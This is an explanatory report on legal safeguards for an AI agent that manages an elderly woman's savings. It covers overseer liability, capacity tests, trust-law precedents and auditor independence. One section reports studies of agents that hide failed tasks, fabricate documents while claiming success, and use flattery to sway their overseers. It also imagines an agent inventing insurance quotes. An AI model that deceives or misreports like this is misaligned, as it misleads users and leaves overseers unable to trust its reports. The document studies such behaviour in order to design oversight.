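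If Ruth loses the capacity to manage her money, someone else has to give the agent its instructions. She can choose that person, her attorney, in advance with a durable power of attorney. Otherwise a court may have to appoint a conservator to manage her finances. According to the official comments on the Uniform Directed Trust Act, the act does not cover a settlor's power to revoke a trust, even when an attorney or conservator can exercise it for the settlor. Ruth's document should state whether her attorney may also instruct her AI agent, change its mandate and replace the overseer.

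Suppose Ruth chooses Ana. Ana would then take Ruth's place in any dispute with the overseer, but the argument from autonomy would not protect Ana in the same way, because the money isn't hers. Rule 2165's definition of exploitation expressly includes misuse of a power of attorney or guardianship. If Ana told the agent to send $30,000 to her own account, the overseer should be able to refuse the payment until a court had reviewed it. Ana should also need a court's approval to dismiss the overseer.

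It is often unclear who decides whether a settlor has lost capacity. McCouch (2018) notes in *Revocable Trusts and Fiduciary Accountability* that section 603 of the Uniform Trust Code depends on the settlor's capacity but provides no way to determine it. States have filled this gap differently. *Settlor's powers* (2023), in the Missouri Revised Statutes, presumes that a settlor has capacity until a court rules otherwise or the trustee receives a written certificate from at least one licensed doctor.

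Maine avoids the question by having the trustee owe duties only to the settlor for as long as the trust is revocable, whether or not the settlor has capacity (Maine Revised Statutes, *Settlor's powers; powers of withdrawal*). That could leave a trustee answerable only to someone too ill to notice a theft. McCouch argues that courts have been more practical than such wording suggests, letting other beneficiaries sue over breaches the settlor neither knew about nor approved. In a Michigan case that ended in 2019, the courts let a contingent beneficiary enforce a revocable trust, according to McDermott's *Trustees of Revocable Trusts*. Ana could not rely on these cases, because Ruth's savings are not in a trust.

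The overseer should not decide whether Ruth has the mental capacity to make her own decisions. Trust law would permit it, since the official comments list determining a settlor's capacity among the powers that a trust may give a director. But an overseer with that power could treat Ruth's disagreement with it as evidence that she lacks capacity. It could reason that nobody in her right mind would send $30,000 to a stranger, and so turn a ten-day hold into a permanent refusal.

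The agent might notice a decline before anyone else, since it sees whether Ruth pays the same bill twice or asks the same question every morning. But it would be no better a judge, because its provider might profit from a user who could no longer cancel the service.

Even a fairly accurate test, run in good faith, would misjudge many people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users lack capacity, and the agent flags 90% of them but also 5% of the others. It would flag 45 people who lack capacity and about 48 who don't. A flag could reasonably prompt a conversation with Ruth and an offer to arrange a doctor's appointment, but it should not change who controls her money.

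Missouri requires only one doctor's certificate, which is quick to get, but a relative who wanted control might ask several doctors until one agreed. Ruth could require certificates from two doctors, naming one herself while well and barring the overseer, the provider and anyone who will inherit from choosing the other. The doctors should answer a narrow question, as they do in Missouri, where the certificate concerns only the capacity to revoke the trust, because Ruth might be unable to assess an annuity but still able to choose her groceries. She should receive a copy of each certificate and be able to challenge it in court. The certificates should also expire, perhaps after six months, because confusion after an operation or an infection can pass.

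### $30,000 for Martin

The man Ruth met online calls himself Martin. He tells her that he is an engineer, that he is in a hospital abroad, and that the doctors will not operate until he pays. On Monday, Ruth orders her agent to send him $30,000.

The payment exceeds $5,000 and goes to someone new, so the agent has to notify the professional and wait two days. The agent mentions in its notice that the account is in another person's name and that Martin has asked Ruth not to tell her family. Ana receives an alert about a large payment to a new recipient, but it doesn't include Martin's name or messages. The professional calls Ruth that afternoon, when Martin is not on the line to coach her.

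The professional should focus on facts that Ruth can check, such as whether Martin will make a video call. They could find the hospital's number in a public directory and ask how to pay a patient's bill directly. If Martin is real, paying the hospital would help him as much as a transfer would, so if he objects, Ruth has some reason to doubt him.

By Wednesday, Martin has avoided the video call twice, but Ruth still wants to pay. The professional holds the payment for ten business days and sends her the reasons. If the hospital confirms that Martin is a patient there and owes $30,000, the professional should end the hold that day. If the hospital has no record of him, Ruth will probably cancel the payment.

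The hospital may refuse to discuss patients. If Ruth has heard all the evidence after ten business days and still wants to pay, the agent sends the money. She could lose 7.5% of her savings because the rules don't allow a final refusal. Before the agent sends the money, the professional can report the case to the state's adult protective services. If Ruth has to sell investments to make the payment, her broker can also place its own hold for up to eleven weeks.

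But if Ruth cannot remember on Wednesday who Martin is or why she wanted to pay him, the professional should ask for the medical assessment she agreed to in advance, and the payment should wait for the result. If the two doctors find that she cannot make this decision, her attorney makes it. If they find that she can, the choice remains hers, and the assessment should not extend the hold beyond the original ten days unless a court orders it.

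Ruth can still open her bank's website on Monday evening and send the money herself, because the overseer controls only the agent. She could authorise the professional in advance to warn her bank when a hold begins, but the bank would still decide whether to delay the payment.

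## What is the overseer liable for, and who pays?

If the professional had consented to the $30,000 payment to Martin on Monday without ringing Ruth or noticing that the account was in another person's name, Martin would have vanished with the money, and Ruth would want someone else to repay it. No court has ruled on an overseer's liability, so the closest guidance comes from the law on outsiders who hold powers over trustees.

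### Whoever holds the power owes the duty

The Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Directed Trust Act is based on the idea that whoever holds a power should be responsible for how they use it. Under section 8, a trust director owes the same duties in using a power, or failing to use it, as a trustee would in a similar position. A director who chooses a trust's investments must therefore choose them as carefully and loyally as a trustee. Utah enacted this rule almost word for word in the Utah Code's *Duty and liability of trust director* (2025).

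Under Section 9, the trustee must take reasonable steps to carry out the director's orders and is not liable for the result, unless complying would be "willful misconduct". The Utah Code's *Duty and liability of directed trustee* (2025) also lets a trustee who has reasonable doubts ask a court what to do.

Morley and Sitkoff, who helped to draft section 9, explain the choice behind it in *Making Directed Trusts Work* (2018). Suppose a director orders a trustee to sell trust property cheaply to the director's spouse. The laws of Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota, read literally, would protect the trustee even if the trustee knew the sale breached the director's duty. The drafters instead followed states such as Delaware, where the trustee is liable for willful misconduct. The act does not define that term, but Delaware limits it to intentional wrongdoing, such as conduct designed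 to defraud, which excludes even recklessness.

The drafters also doubted that judges would accept a trustee with no duties at all. In a 2002 Virginia case, an outsider controlled a trust's investments and failed to spread the risk. The court did not blame the trustee for that failure, but held the trustee liable for not warning the beneficiaries. Section 11 of the act removes this duty to warn. Unless the trust document provides otherwise, trustees and directors need not monitor each other or tell anyone that they would have acted differently. A trustee or director who chooses to monitor the other does not have to continue.

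Together, these rules would make Ruth's professional liable for the decisions that reach them, without making them responsible for finding mistakes elsewhere. The professional would be liable for carelessly approving the $60,000 annuity or ignoring the notice about it, but not for an overpriced grocery order they had no power to block.

A power to remove a trustee falls outside the act. According to Morley and Sitkoff, settlors commonly granted this power as a practice separate from directed trusts, and the drafters left it alone. Someone who holds only this power therefore has none of a director's duties under the act, though the document can impose duties.

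State laws differ so much that a trust might end up with no one liable. Ferges, Dibble and colleagues, in *Who's the Boss?*, ask whether a settlor could release both the trustee and the director from fiduciary duties, and whether the result would still be a trust. Delaware allows a trust document to make a director a non-fiduciary, and in 2017 a court there dismissed a complaint against a director because the director was not a fiduciary.

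Ruth could face the same gap if her overseer's contract disclaimed every duty and the agent's provider treated the overseer's consent as final. Section 9 offers a partial model for closing it. A director's release of a trustee from liability has no effect if the trustee obtained it improperly or the director did not know the material facts. If Ruth's contracts applied this rule to consent, the provider could not rely on the overseer's approval of the $1,100 insurance renewal when its notice had left out the $700 quote.

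### Robert McLean's trust

A lawsuit in Missouri tested what a protector owes when his main power is to remove trustees. A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean quadriplegic. His lawyer, J. Michael Ponder, won a large settlement, which went into a trust meant to supplement McLean's government benefits. Ponder became the trust's protector, with the power to remove and appoint trustees. Under the trust document, he held this power "in a fiduciary capacity" but would not be liable "for any action taken in good faith".

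The original trustees resigned in 1999, and Ponder replaced them with Patrick Davis (another lawyer), Davis's firm, and Daniel Rau. Davis had referred Robert's case to Ponder. The new trustees had also referred other clients to Ponder over the years and received a share of the fees.

The trust later alleged that Robert and his lawyer had told Ponder in the summer of 2000 that the trustees were misspending the money. Ponder did not remove them. In July 2001 Davis resigned as trustee and Ponder as protector. By the trust's account, its assets fell from just over $1 million in August 1999 to about $180,000 in 2002.

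Robert's mother, Linda, became a trustee and sued. The other defendants settled, but Ponder argued that he had no duty to supervise or remove the trustees, according to IFC Review's *The Trust Protector in the US*. A judge ruled for him in 2005 without a trial.

The Missouri Court of Appeals reversed that decision. Burrell's *Robert T. McLean v. Patrick Davis* (2009) notes that this was the first time the court had considered a protector's duties. The court found that the trust had a claim worth trying and sent the case back for the trial court to determine what Ponder owed and to whom.

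In 2011, shortly before the trial, the judge concluded that Ponder "had no obligation to monitor" the trustees, because the trust document let him remove them but gave him no power to supervise them. The judge also said that Ponder could not simply ignore conduct that threatened the trust's purposes, and that if he knew about it, he might have had a duty to remove the trustee responsible.

The case then failed for lack of proof. After Linda's lawyers had presented their evidence, the judge ruled for Ponder without letting the jury decide. The trust's expert had testified that Ponder should have replaced the trustees in December 1999. The trustees had spent 22% of the fund in the previous three months, but there was no evidence that new trustees could have recovered that money. No witness identified improper spending after that date or explained what different trustees would have done, and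 Robert would have had living expenses whoever managed the money.

In *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust vs. J. Michael Ponder* (2013), the appeal court upheld the ruling against the trust because the trust had not shown that Ponder's inaction caused a loss. The trust's lawyer had pointed to records showing a fall of almost $1 million, but the judge replied that "those documents don't say why". The lack of proof of causation was enough to decide the appeal, so the court did not resolve the dispute about Ponder's duties.

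### Does a power to remove create a duty to watch?

The Missouri trial judge concluded that a protector need not look for misconduct but may have to act on misconduct they learn of. This is one judge's reading of one document, but it fits the act's default and makes sense for a protector who receives little or no pay. If Ruth's professional had to watch the agent because they could freeze it, they would have to read its whole log, and their $300 a year pays for only fifteen minutes a month.

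This rule rewards ignorance, because a protector who leaves letters unopened may never learn enough to have a duty. Robert had a lawyer who could complain for him, but Ruth might be in hospital and unaware that anything was wrong.

Ruth's contract should therefore assign the monitoring to a person or to software, and specify when the professional has to act. Morley and Sitkoff describe trust powers that arise only on request, so that the director does not have to monitor the trust until then. Ruth could adapt this idea by having software compare the agent's log with her mandate and bank statements every day. The professional would have two business days to respond if the software reported a payment outside the mandate, or if Ruth or Ana complained. The two days would start when the message arrived, whether or not the professional opened it.

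Good records would also help Ruth avoid the McLean trust's problem with proof. Suppose her agent pays $2,000 in February for garden work that nobody has done. Ana reports it on March 1, the professional does nothing, and the agent pays the same company $1,500 in both April and May. Freezing the agent in early March would have prevented only the April and May payments, so Ruth's claim against the professional is for $3,000. If the company did $400 of real work in that time, the claim falls to $2,600.

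### The price of full liability

An overseer who had to repay every loss they missed would be very expensive. The earlier example assumed a 2% yearly chance of a $40,000 loss and an overseer who misses 40% of the agent's bad actions. On those assumptions, the overseer would expect to pay Ruth

0.02 × 0.4 × $40,000 = $320 a year.

That is more than the whole $300 fee. A sensible professional would refuse the job or charge at least $620.

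At the higher price, Ruth's average gain would stay at $40 a year, because the extra $320 would buy insurance that returned $320.

She might still want the insurance, since $40,000 is a tenth of her savings. If she values money by the logarithm of her wealth, covering this risk is worth about $337 a year to her. But buying the insurance would then leave her worse off if lawyers and administration added more than about $17 to the price.

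The better argument for liability is that it can make the overseer more careful. Suppose another half hour of checking a year, which costs $50, would reduce the share of bad actions missed from 40% to 30%. That would save Ruth 0.02 × 0.1 × $40,000 = $80 a year on average. The overseer would save $50 by skipping the extra checking, but having to pay for losses from bad actions it misses gives it a reason to do the work.

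Liability does not have to be unlimited to have this effect. If C is the most the overseer can owe for one loss, the extra checking pays for itself when

0.02 × 0.1 × C > $50,

which means C must be above $25,000.

### Negligence, bad faith and caps

Most losses that an overseer fails to catch will not be the overseer's fault, because a good forgery can fool a careful person. Under a negligence standard, the overseer pays only if they took less care than a competent professional would have in the same position. The care expected should depend on how much review Ruth bought. A half-hour review of an annuity should be enough to find its price and cancellation terms, but not to audit the insurer.

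Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, such as approving every notice without reading it. Bad faith means dishonesty or knowingly acting against Ruth's interests. The table below is based on the assumption that 30% of the missed losses involve at least negligence, 6% at least gross negligence and 1% bad faith. Theft by the overseer is a separate risk.

| What the overseer pays for | Expected cost a year | Effect on care | Who would serve |
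|---|---|---|---|
| Every missed loss | $320 | Strong, but also encourages needless refusals | Few professionals at $300 |
| Negligence, without a cap | $96 | Strong, if a court can recognise carelessness | Professionals with insurance |
| Negligence, up to $40,000 | $96 | The same for a loss of this size | Professionals, who could insure a known maximum |
| Negligence, up to $3,000 | $7 | Too weak to justify the extra half hour | Most professionals |
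| Gross negligence | $19 | Discourages neglect more than haste | Most professionals and some relatives |
| Bad faith | $3 | Hardly any effect on honest carelessness | Most relatives |

Even a cap of $3,000, equal to ten years' fees, gives the overseer little reason to do the extra checking, which costs $50 and saves them only $6 a year. For the professional, liability for negligence, capped at $40,000, seems the best compromise. Their fee would have to rise by about $96 to cover the liability, but Ruth would get that back on average. If the threat of liability led to the extra checking, her yearly gain would rise from $40 to $70. The cap should not apply to bad faith, because an honest professional has little to fear from unlimited liability for dishonesty.

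Ana needs more protection, because an unpaid daughter is unlikely to accept a job that could cost her $40,000 for overlooking an alert. Section 8 does not lower a director's duties just because the director is unpaid, so her agreement would have to limit her liability to bad faith. Damages would also be an odd deterrent for her, since she might eventually inherit the money she paid.

A contract can excuse an overseer from liability only within limits. Under the act, a clause protecting a director works only as far as it would for a trustee, and Morley and Sitkoff warn that a clause that goes too far has no effect. But by default, a doctor who decides whether a settlor has capacity has no duty or liability under the act, because the drafters feared that doctors would otherwise refuse to make that decision. The rules of medical ethics still apply. The two doctors assessing Ruth might want similar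 terms.

An overseer who pays for bad approvals but never for bad refusals will refuse too much. Suppose a storm damages Ruth's roof, and the professional rejects a $6,000 emergency repair without opening the notice. Rain then ruins $8,000 of flooring before Ruth can overrule the refusal. Her contract should treat this refusal like a careless approval. Section 8 does the same for trusts by covering both a director's use of a power and the failure to use it.

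### Indemnity and insurance

Professionals often ask for an indemnity, a promise by someone else to cover claims against them. If Ruth's indemnity covered every claim, including her own, she could win $40,000 from the professional and then have to pay it back. She could reasonably cover claims by outsiders, such as a builder who sues because the professional, acting in good faith, blocked his payment. An indemnity from the agent's provider would cost her nothing, but the professional would then depend on the company whose product they were checking.

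Insurance lets a small firm promise more than it could pay from its own funds. But it can also make the firm less careful, because the insurer now bears most of the loss. If the firm pays only the first $5,000 of each claim, the extra half hour of checking saves it $10 a year. The insurer would therefore have to require the checking or charge more to firms that skipped it.

Liability policies also generally exclude the insured person's deliberate wrongdoing. A bond, which is a guarantee that pays the client, can cover theft. The act applies the rules on trustees' bonds to directors, but Morley and Sitkoff think a bond is normally inappropriate because a director does not usually hold the trust's property. An overseer with only a veto does not hold Ruth's money either, so a bond might not be worth its price.

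Ruth would pay for most of these protections through the fee. Morley and Sitkoff advise states against granting directors the percentage commissions that some trustees receive, because many directors do little work. A commission of 0.5% on Ruth's $400,000 would be $2,000 a year, even if the professional reviewed only three transactions. She should pay for the reviews instead and ask for the cost of insurance to be listed separately.

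### Who answers for an AI overseer?

Ruth cannot sue an AI overseer itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares software with a human agent whose client authorises up to $100 for an overnight delivery. If the agent spends $150 without good reason, they owe the extra $50. Software cannot pay the difference, and the threat of a penalty does not deter it.

The most obvious defendant is the operator, the firm that sells the overseer service to Ruth. It has a contract with her, chooses the model and sets the rules for approving payments. The overseer's provider, which supplies the model, may be a different company. Ruth might have no contract with the provider, and she would probably have to show that the model itself was defective, when the operator's rules might have been the cause. If one company does both jobs, she doesn't have to work out which company to sue.

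Sometimes the loss stays with Ruth. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviewed the terms. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees. An honest shop that received this order could normally keep the money, and the customer would have to claim against whoever supplied the bot. The terms of service may leave the loss with the customer anyway. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan does this with losses caused by an AI agent.

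Companies cannot always escape liability by blaming their software. Riedl and Desai also mention an Air Canada chatbot that promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes making it possible to sue an AI agent directly. It draws on maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly take an agent's operating funds or stop its software from running. The proposal is meant for agents that earn the money they run on and have no identifiable owner. If an overseer has a known operator, the same rule could protect the operator from liability. The operator might give the overseer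 an account with $500 in it and argue that Ruth could claim nothing more.

Full liability would be even harder to finance for an AI overseer than for a professional. The AI from a different provider was assumed to miss 51% of losses, or $408 a year for Ruth, while the service cost only $20 a year to run. Its mistakes would also tend to affect many clients at once, whereas a tired professional might harm only one. Suppose an operator has 10,000 clients paying $20 a year each, and one type of fake invoice gets past the model for 1% of them. If each of those clients loses $12,000, the total is $1.2 million, six times the operator's yearly income. The operator could go bankrupt before most of the victims had filed a claim.

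A limit on each client's claim would not fully protect the operator from such an event. A limit on total claims would, but if it were $600,000, these clients would recover only half of their losses. Ruth should ask how much insurance the operator has for a single failure affecting many clients, as well as how much it promises her.

### What product-liability law covers

Product-liability law can help people who have no contract with the company responsible. The European Union has had such rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product from December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

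Under the new rules, a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Each country has to put the directive into its own law, and Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

ActuIA reports that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, which is the directive's main weakness for an agent like Ruth's. The directive also covers damage to property and the destruction of personal data. If a European user's agent deleted irreplaceable family photographs, the user might have a claim. If the agent paid $12,000 to a fake roofer, the user would need another legal basis, such as breach of contract, for a claim over the agent or over an AI overseer that approved the payment.

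Ruth is American, so the directive would probably not help her anyway. American product-liability law often excludes purely financial losses too, under the economic loss rule.

The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault caused harm done by AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the parliament disagree about whether to bring back such rules. For now, Ruth's protection depends mainly on her contracts.

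### When two companies blame each other

Suppose one company runs Ruth's agent and another runs her AI overseer. The agent receives the fake $12,000 roofing invoice and tells the overseer that Ruth has used the roofer before. The overseer approves the payment, and the money is gone.

The agent's provider argues that the overseer had the final decision. The overseer's operator replies that it relied on the agent's description. Both accounts are accurate, but Ruth cannot afford a long legal dispute. At an assumed $400 an hour, thirty hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as she lost.

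Section 10 of the Uniform Directed Trust Act protects a trustee or director who relies on information from the other, unless doing so is willful misconduct. Applied here, the rule would protect the overseer's operator, because the false statement came from the agent. But the agent may have copied that statement from the scammer's email, and its provider could say that it had been careful too. The contracts therefore need to make each company responsible for particular checks. The agent's provider might guarantee that its notices match Ruth's records, and the overseer's operator might guarantee that it compares the name on the bank account with the name on the invoice.

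| What the records show | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The notice contradicted Ruth's own records or left out a required fact | Agent's provider |
| The notice was accurate, but the overseer approved a payment outside the mandate | Overseer's operator |
| The overseer refused, and the agent paid anyway | Agent's provider |
| Both companies skipped a check they had promised | Both, half each |
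| A required record is missing | The company that should have kept it |
| Both did their checks, and the forgery fooled them | Ruth, unless she has insurance |

To apply these rules, someone must be able to reconstruct what happened. Each company should save the exact notice, the version of Ruth's mandate in force, the model version, the decision with its reasons, and the time of each step. It should digitally sign its records and send Ruth a copy at once, so that neither company can alter them after a dispute begins. The bank's confirmation would show whether the payment went out before or after the overseer's answer. The companies should keep these records until the legal deadline for a claim has passed.

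Ruth should also not have to wait while the companies argue. Both contracts could require each company to pay her half within 30 days of it becoming clear that at least one of them broke its promises. In this case, each would pay her $6,000. If the records then showed that Ruth had never used the roofer and that the overseer had done its own check properly, the agent's provider would repay the operator its $6,000. If the overseer had also skipped the check on the account name, each company would bear its own half.

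## How can the overseer be kept independent?

Liability works only if someone can show that the overseer did something wrong, and a biased overseer may leave no proof. If the professional approves every investment that earns Ruth's provider a commission, each approval can look reasonable on its own. Such an overseer has been captured, which means they have come to serve the provider, the agent, a relative or themselves instead of Ruth. This can happen without a bribe, and the overseer may not notice it.

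### Four routes to capture

The most familiar threat to an overseer's independence is money. Suppose the provider shows new users a list of recommended overseers, and the professional gets 1,000 clients that way, each paying $150 a year. Ruth can take away only $150, but the provider can take away $150,000 by dropping the professional from the list. The professional therefore has a reason to please the provider, even if the provider never asks for a favour. According to Estate Administration's *Section 23.8 Trust Protectors* (2014), the protector in the McLean lawsuit was accused of letting the trustees take liberties because he had a business relationship with them.

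A relative who serves as overseer can gain from their own decisions even if nobody pays them. WealthBriefing describes a Bahamian case, *Rawson Trust v Perlman*, in which a trust had four protectors, all of them beneficiaries. The trustees could not use any of their powers unless all four protectors agreed. After a dispute, the settlor's wife consented to moving the money into another trust, which named her as its only protector. Ana's expected inheritance would give her a similar but milder conflict of interest.

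An overseer with no financial interest can still end up serving the agent if everything they know comes from it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested agents built on 11 language models on 200 everyday tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing document. When asked a question about a file they could not open, agents running on Kimi-k2 answered without mentioning the problem 97.5% of the time. The lowest rate was 27.5%, for GPT-4.1. Some agents that could not download a document wrote a fake one, saved it and reported success. Nobody had asked the agents to deceive the user, and extra instructions reduced the deception only to a limited extent.

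Those models date from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but users have continued to report similar behaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found complaints about agents misrepresenting their actions in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Forum posts cannot show how common a failure is, but the researchers also questioned 73 experienced users, who thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice.

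Suppose Ruth's home insurance is due for renewal and the comparison website is down. The agent might invent two quotes above $1,100, and an honest professional would then approve the renewal. Guo and colleagues also found that strict answer formats made concealment more frequent. A notice that asks for three quotes should therefore let the agent report that it found only one.

The agent might also win the overseer over in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had volunteers answer hard questions, many about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. When volunteers learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without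 that feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time, and did no better at telling it from a good one.

In another of the experiments, volunteers followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Volunteers could often tell that an adviser was unreliable, but not whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

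Many of the volunteers were psychology students, and a professional should know far more about annuities than they did about physics puzzles. Ruth's agent also would not normally be told to argue for falsehoods. But a professional gets even less feedback than the volunteers did, because it can take ten years to find out that an annuity was a bad purchase. A polite agent that always has an answer could earn a good deal of the professional's trust in that time.

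Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with an adviser persuaded people much more than a simple statement of the adviser's answer. The professional should therefore decide from a written notice and its supporting documents, and put any questions to the agent in writing. Keeping compliments and urgent language out of the notices would also help.

### Polluters who paid their own auditors

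The best evidence on the first route comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could look for one who would give it a favourable report.

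Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the audit found.
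- Engineering colleges that did not compete for this work repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors, audits showed 7% of readings for fine airborne particles and droplets above the legal limit. When the colleges repeated the readings, they found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, often only just within it.

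The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them at random than at plants that had hired them. The difference therefore came more from the arrangement than from the choice of better firms.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for these plants, threatening closure or cutting off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

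The experiment cannot show which change mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. Higher pay without checks, for example, would give an auditor more money to keep. They also measured results for only two years and warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

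### What carries over to a household

In a household, the provider is like the factory in Gujarat, because it would benefit from a lenient overseer. Ruth wants to know if her agent is cheating her, so she can pay the professional herself without creating the same conflict of interest. If providers had to fund overseers, perhaps for people who could not afford one, each provider could pay a levy into a central fund that chose the overseer and set the fee.

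The overseer's fee also has to be high enough to cover the work. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. If an overseer offered to read every one of her agent's actions for $50 a year, Ruth should suspect that the overseer would not read them all.

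The experiment's repeat checks carry over less well. A college can repeat a pollution reading and get nearly the same number. Repeat checks on an overseer can establish whether they opened the documents, noticed the commission and compared the price, but they are much less useful for deciding whether the annuity suited Ruth, because two careful professionals can disagree about that.

Unlike a factory, Ruth also needs an overseer she likes and is willing to talk to about her health, and random assignment would not let her choose one. An independent body could instead pick three professionals at random and let her choose among them. The factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas Ruth's overseer can only advise her to leave her provider, and losing one user would hardly affect a provider with millions.

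### What the law expects of a loyal protector

In the Bermuda case that settled how freely protectors may use a veto, Briggs and Richards also described three duties of a fiduciary protector. The law treats anyone who accepts the role as having voluntarily undertaken these duties.

Under the no-profit duty, a fiduciary may not use the position to make an unauthorised gain. If an insurer paid the professional $300 for approving the $5,200-a-year annuity, the professional would breach the duty even though the annuity was the best available. Ruth would not have to prove that the payment changed the decision, which she could almost never do.

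The no-conflict duty applies even before a protector has gained anything from a conflicting interest. A professional who hopes to manage the provider's pension fund has a reason to be lenient with the provider's agent, even if the job never comes. Together, these duties require protectors to act with "single-minded loyalty" to the beneficiaries, and not to serve themselves or anyone else. Briggs and Richards say this rules out serving the settlor too, which hardly matters for Ruth because she is both the settlor and the beneficiary.

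Under the proper-purpose duty, a protector may not use a veto to pressure trustees about matters that do not need the protector's consent. For example, the professional could not veto Ruth's $12,000 roof repair to make her move her savings to a fund the professional preferred. Nobody would profit, but the professional would be using a power over one decision to control another.

These duties bind only fiduciaries, and not every protector is one, so an overseer's contract would have to adopt them expressly. It should also require the overseer to disclose each year any dealings with the provider, insurers and Ruth's relatives, since Ruth cannot sue over a payment she does not know about.

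*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* draws on fiduciary law for three responses to a conflict of interest: eliminate it, neutralise it, or stop acting. The professional could eliminate the conflict over the pension fund by promising not to take the job. If the conflict affected only one decision, they could neutralise it by having someone else decide. If most of their clients came from the provider, they should give up the role.

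### Testing the rules

Contract rules can prevent some of this. A useful way to test each rule is to ask how a provider, relative or overseer might get round it.

**The provider should not pay the overseer.** A provider could comply with this rule and still reward a lenient overseer with referrals, free software or a place on its list of overseers. It could also punish a strict one by delaying or withholding the early access overseers need to test new versions of the agent. The rule should therefore cover anything valuable that the provider can choose to give or withhold. All qualified overseers should get the same access and appear on the list in random order.

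**Amendments should not benefit the overseer.** This rule should cover the overseer's fee, powers, length of service and liability, and any gains for their family or employer. It would stop a professional overseer from rewriting the mandate to require a paid review of every payment above $500. But it would not restrict vetoes, which Ana could still use to protect her inheritance.

The professional should have read-only access to Ruth's bank statements, directly from the bank rather than through the agent. When the agent claims that Ruth has used a roofer before, the professional can look for an earlier payment. This check takes little effort and helps catch false claims, but it does not reveal a bad deal, so for large purchases the professional should also get at least one price without the agent's help.

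**Fixed terms.** An overseer who can lose the job at any moment may avoid giving unwelcome answers. A three-year term would protect the professional from dismissal by the provider or Ruth's relatives, but Ruth should remain free to end it whenever she likes. Limits on length of service achieve little by themselves. In Gujarat, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and its teams had to be recertified every two years. The false reports continued, presumably because the next auditor had the same incentives. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as Ruth's overseer would.

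**Random outside checks.** Ruth has about three large decisions a year, so checking 20% of them would mean one check every 20 months. That is too few to reveal a pattern. Checks work better across all of a professional's clients. Suppose the professional has 1,000 clients and reviews 3,000 decisions a year, and another firm checks 60 of them at $50 each. This costs $3 per client. If the professional approved one decision in ten without reading the file, and a check always revealed this, the chance that all 60 checks would miss it is

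0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

The same 60 checks would cost $150 per client for a professional with only 20 clients, so small practices might have to share a checker.

The checking firm could also send the professional invented proposals, such as a fake invoice with a mismatched account name, and block any resulting payment. Unlike a decision about an annuity, these tests have a known right answer. The results would give the professional the kind of prompt feedback that helped volunteers recognise a bad adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

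**Two overseers for irreversible acts.** Suppose each overseer approves 30% of bad proposals and refuses 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. These rates are assumptions. The result depends heavily on what happens when they disagree:

| Rule | Bad proposals that go ahead | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Both must consent | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
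| Both must refuse, as in the Bermuda trusts | 1 − 0.7² = 51% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

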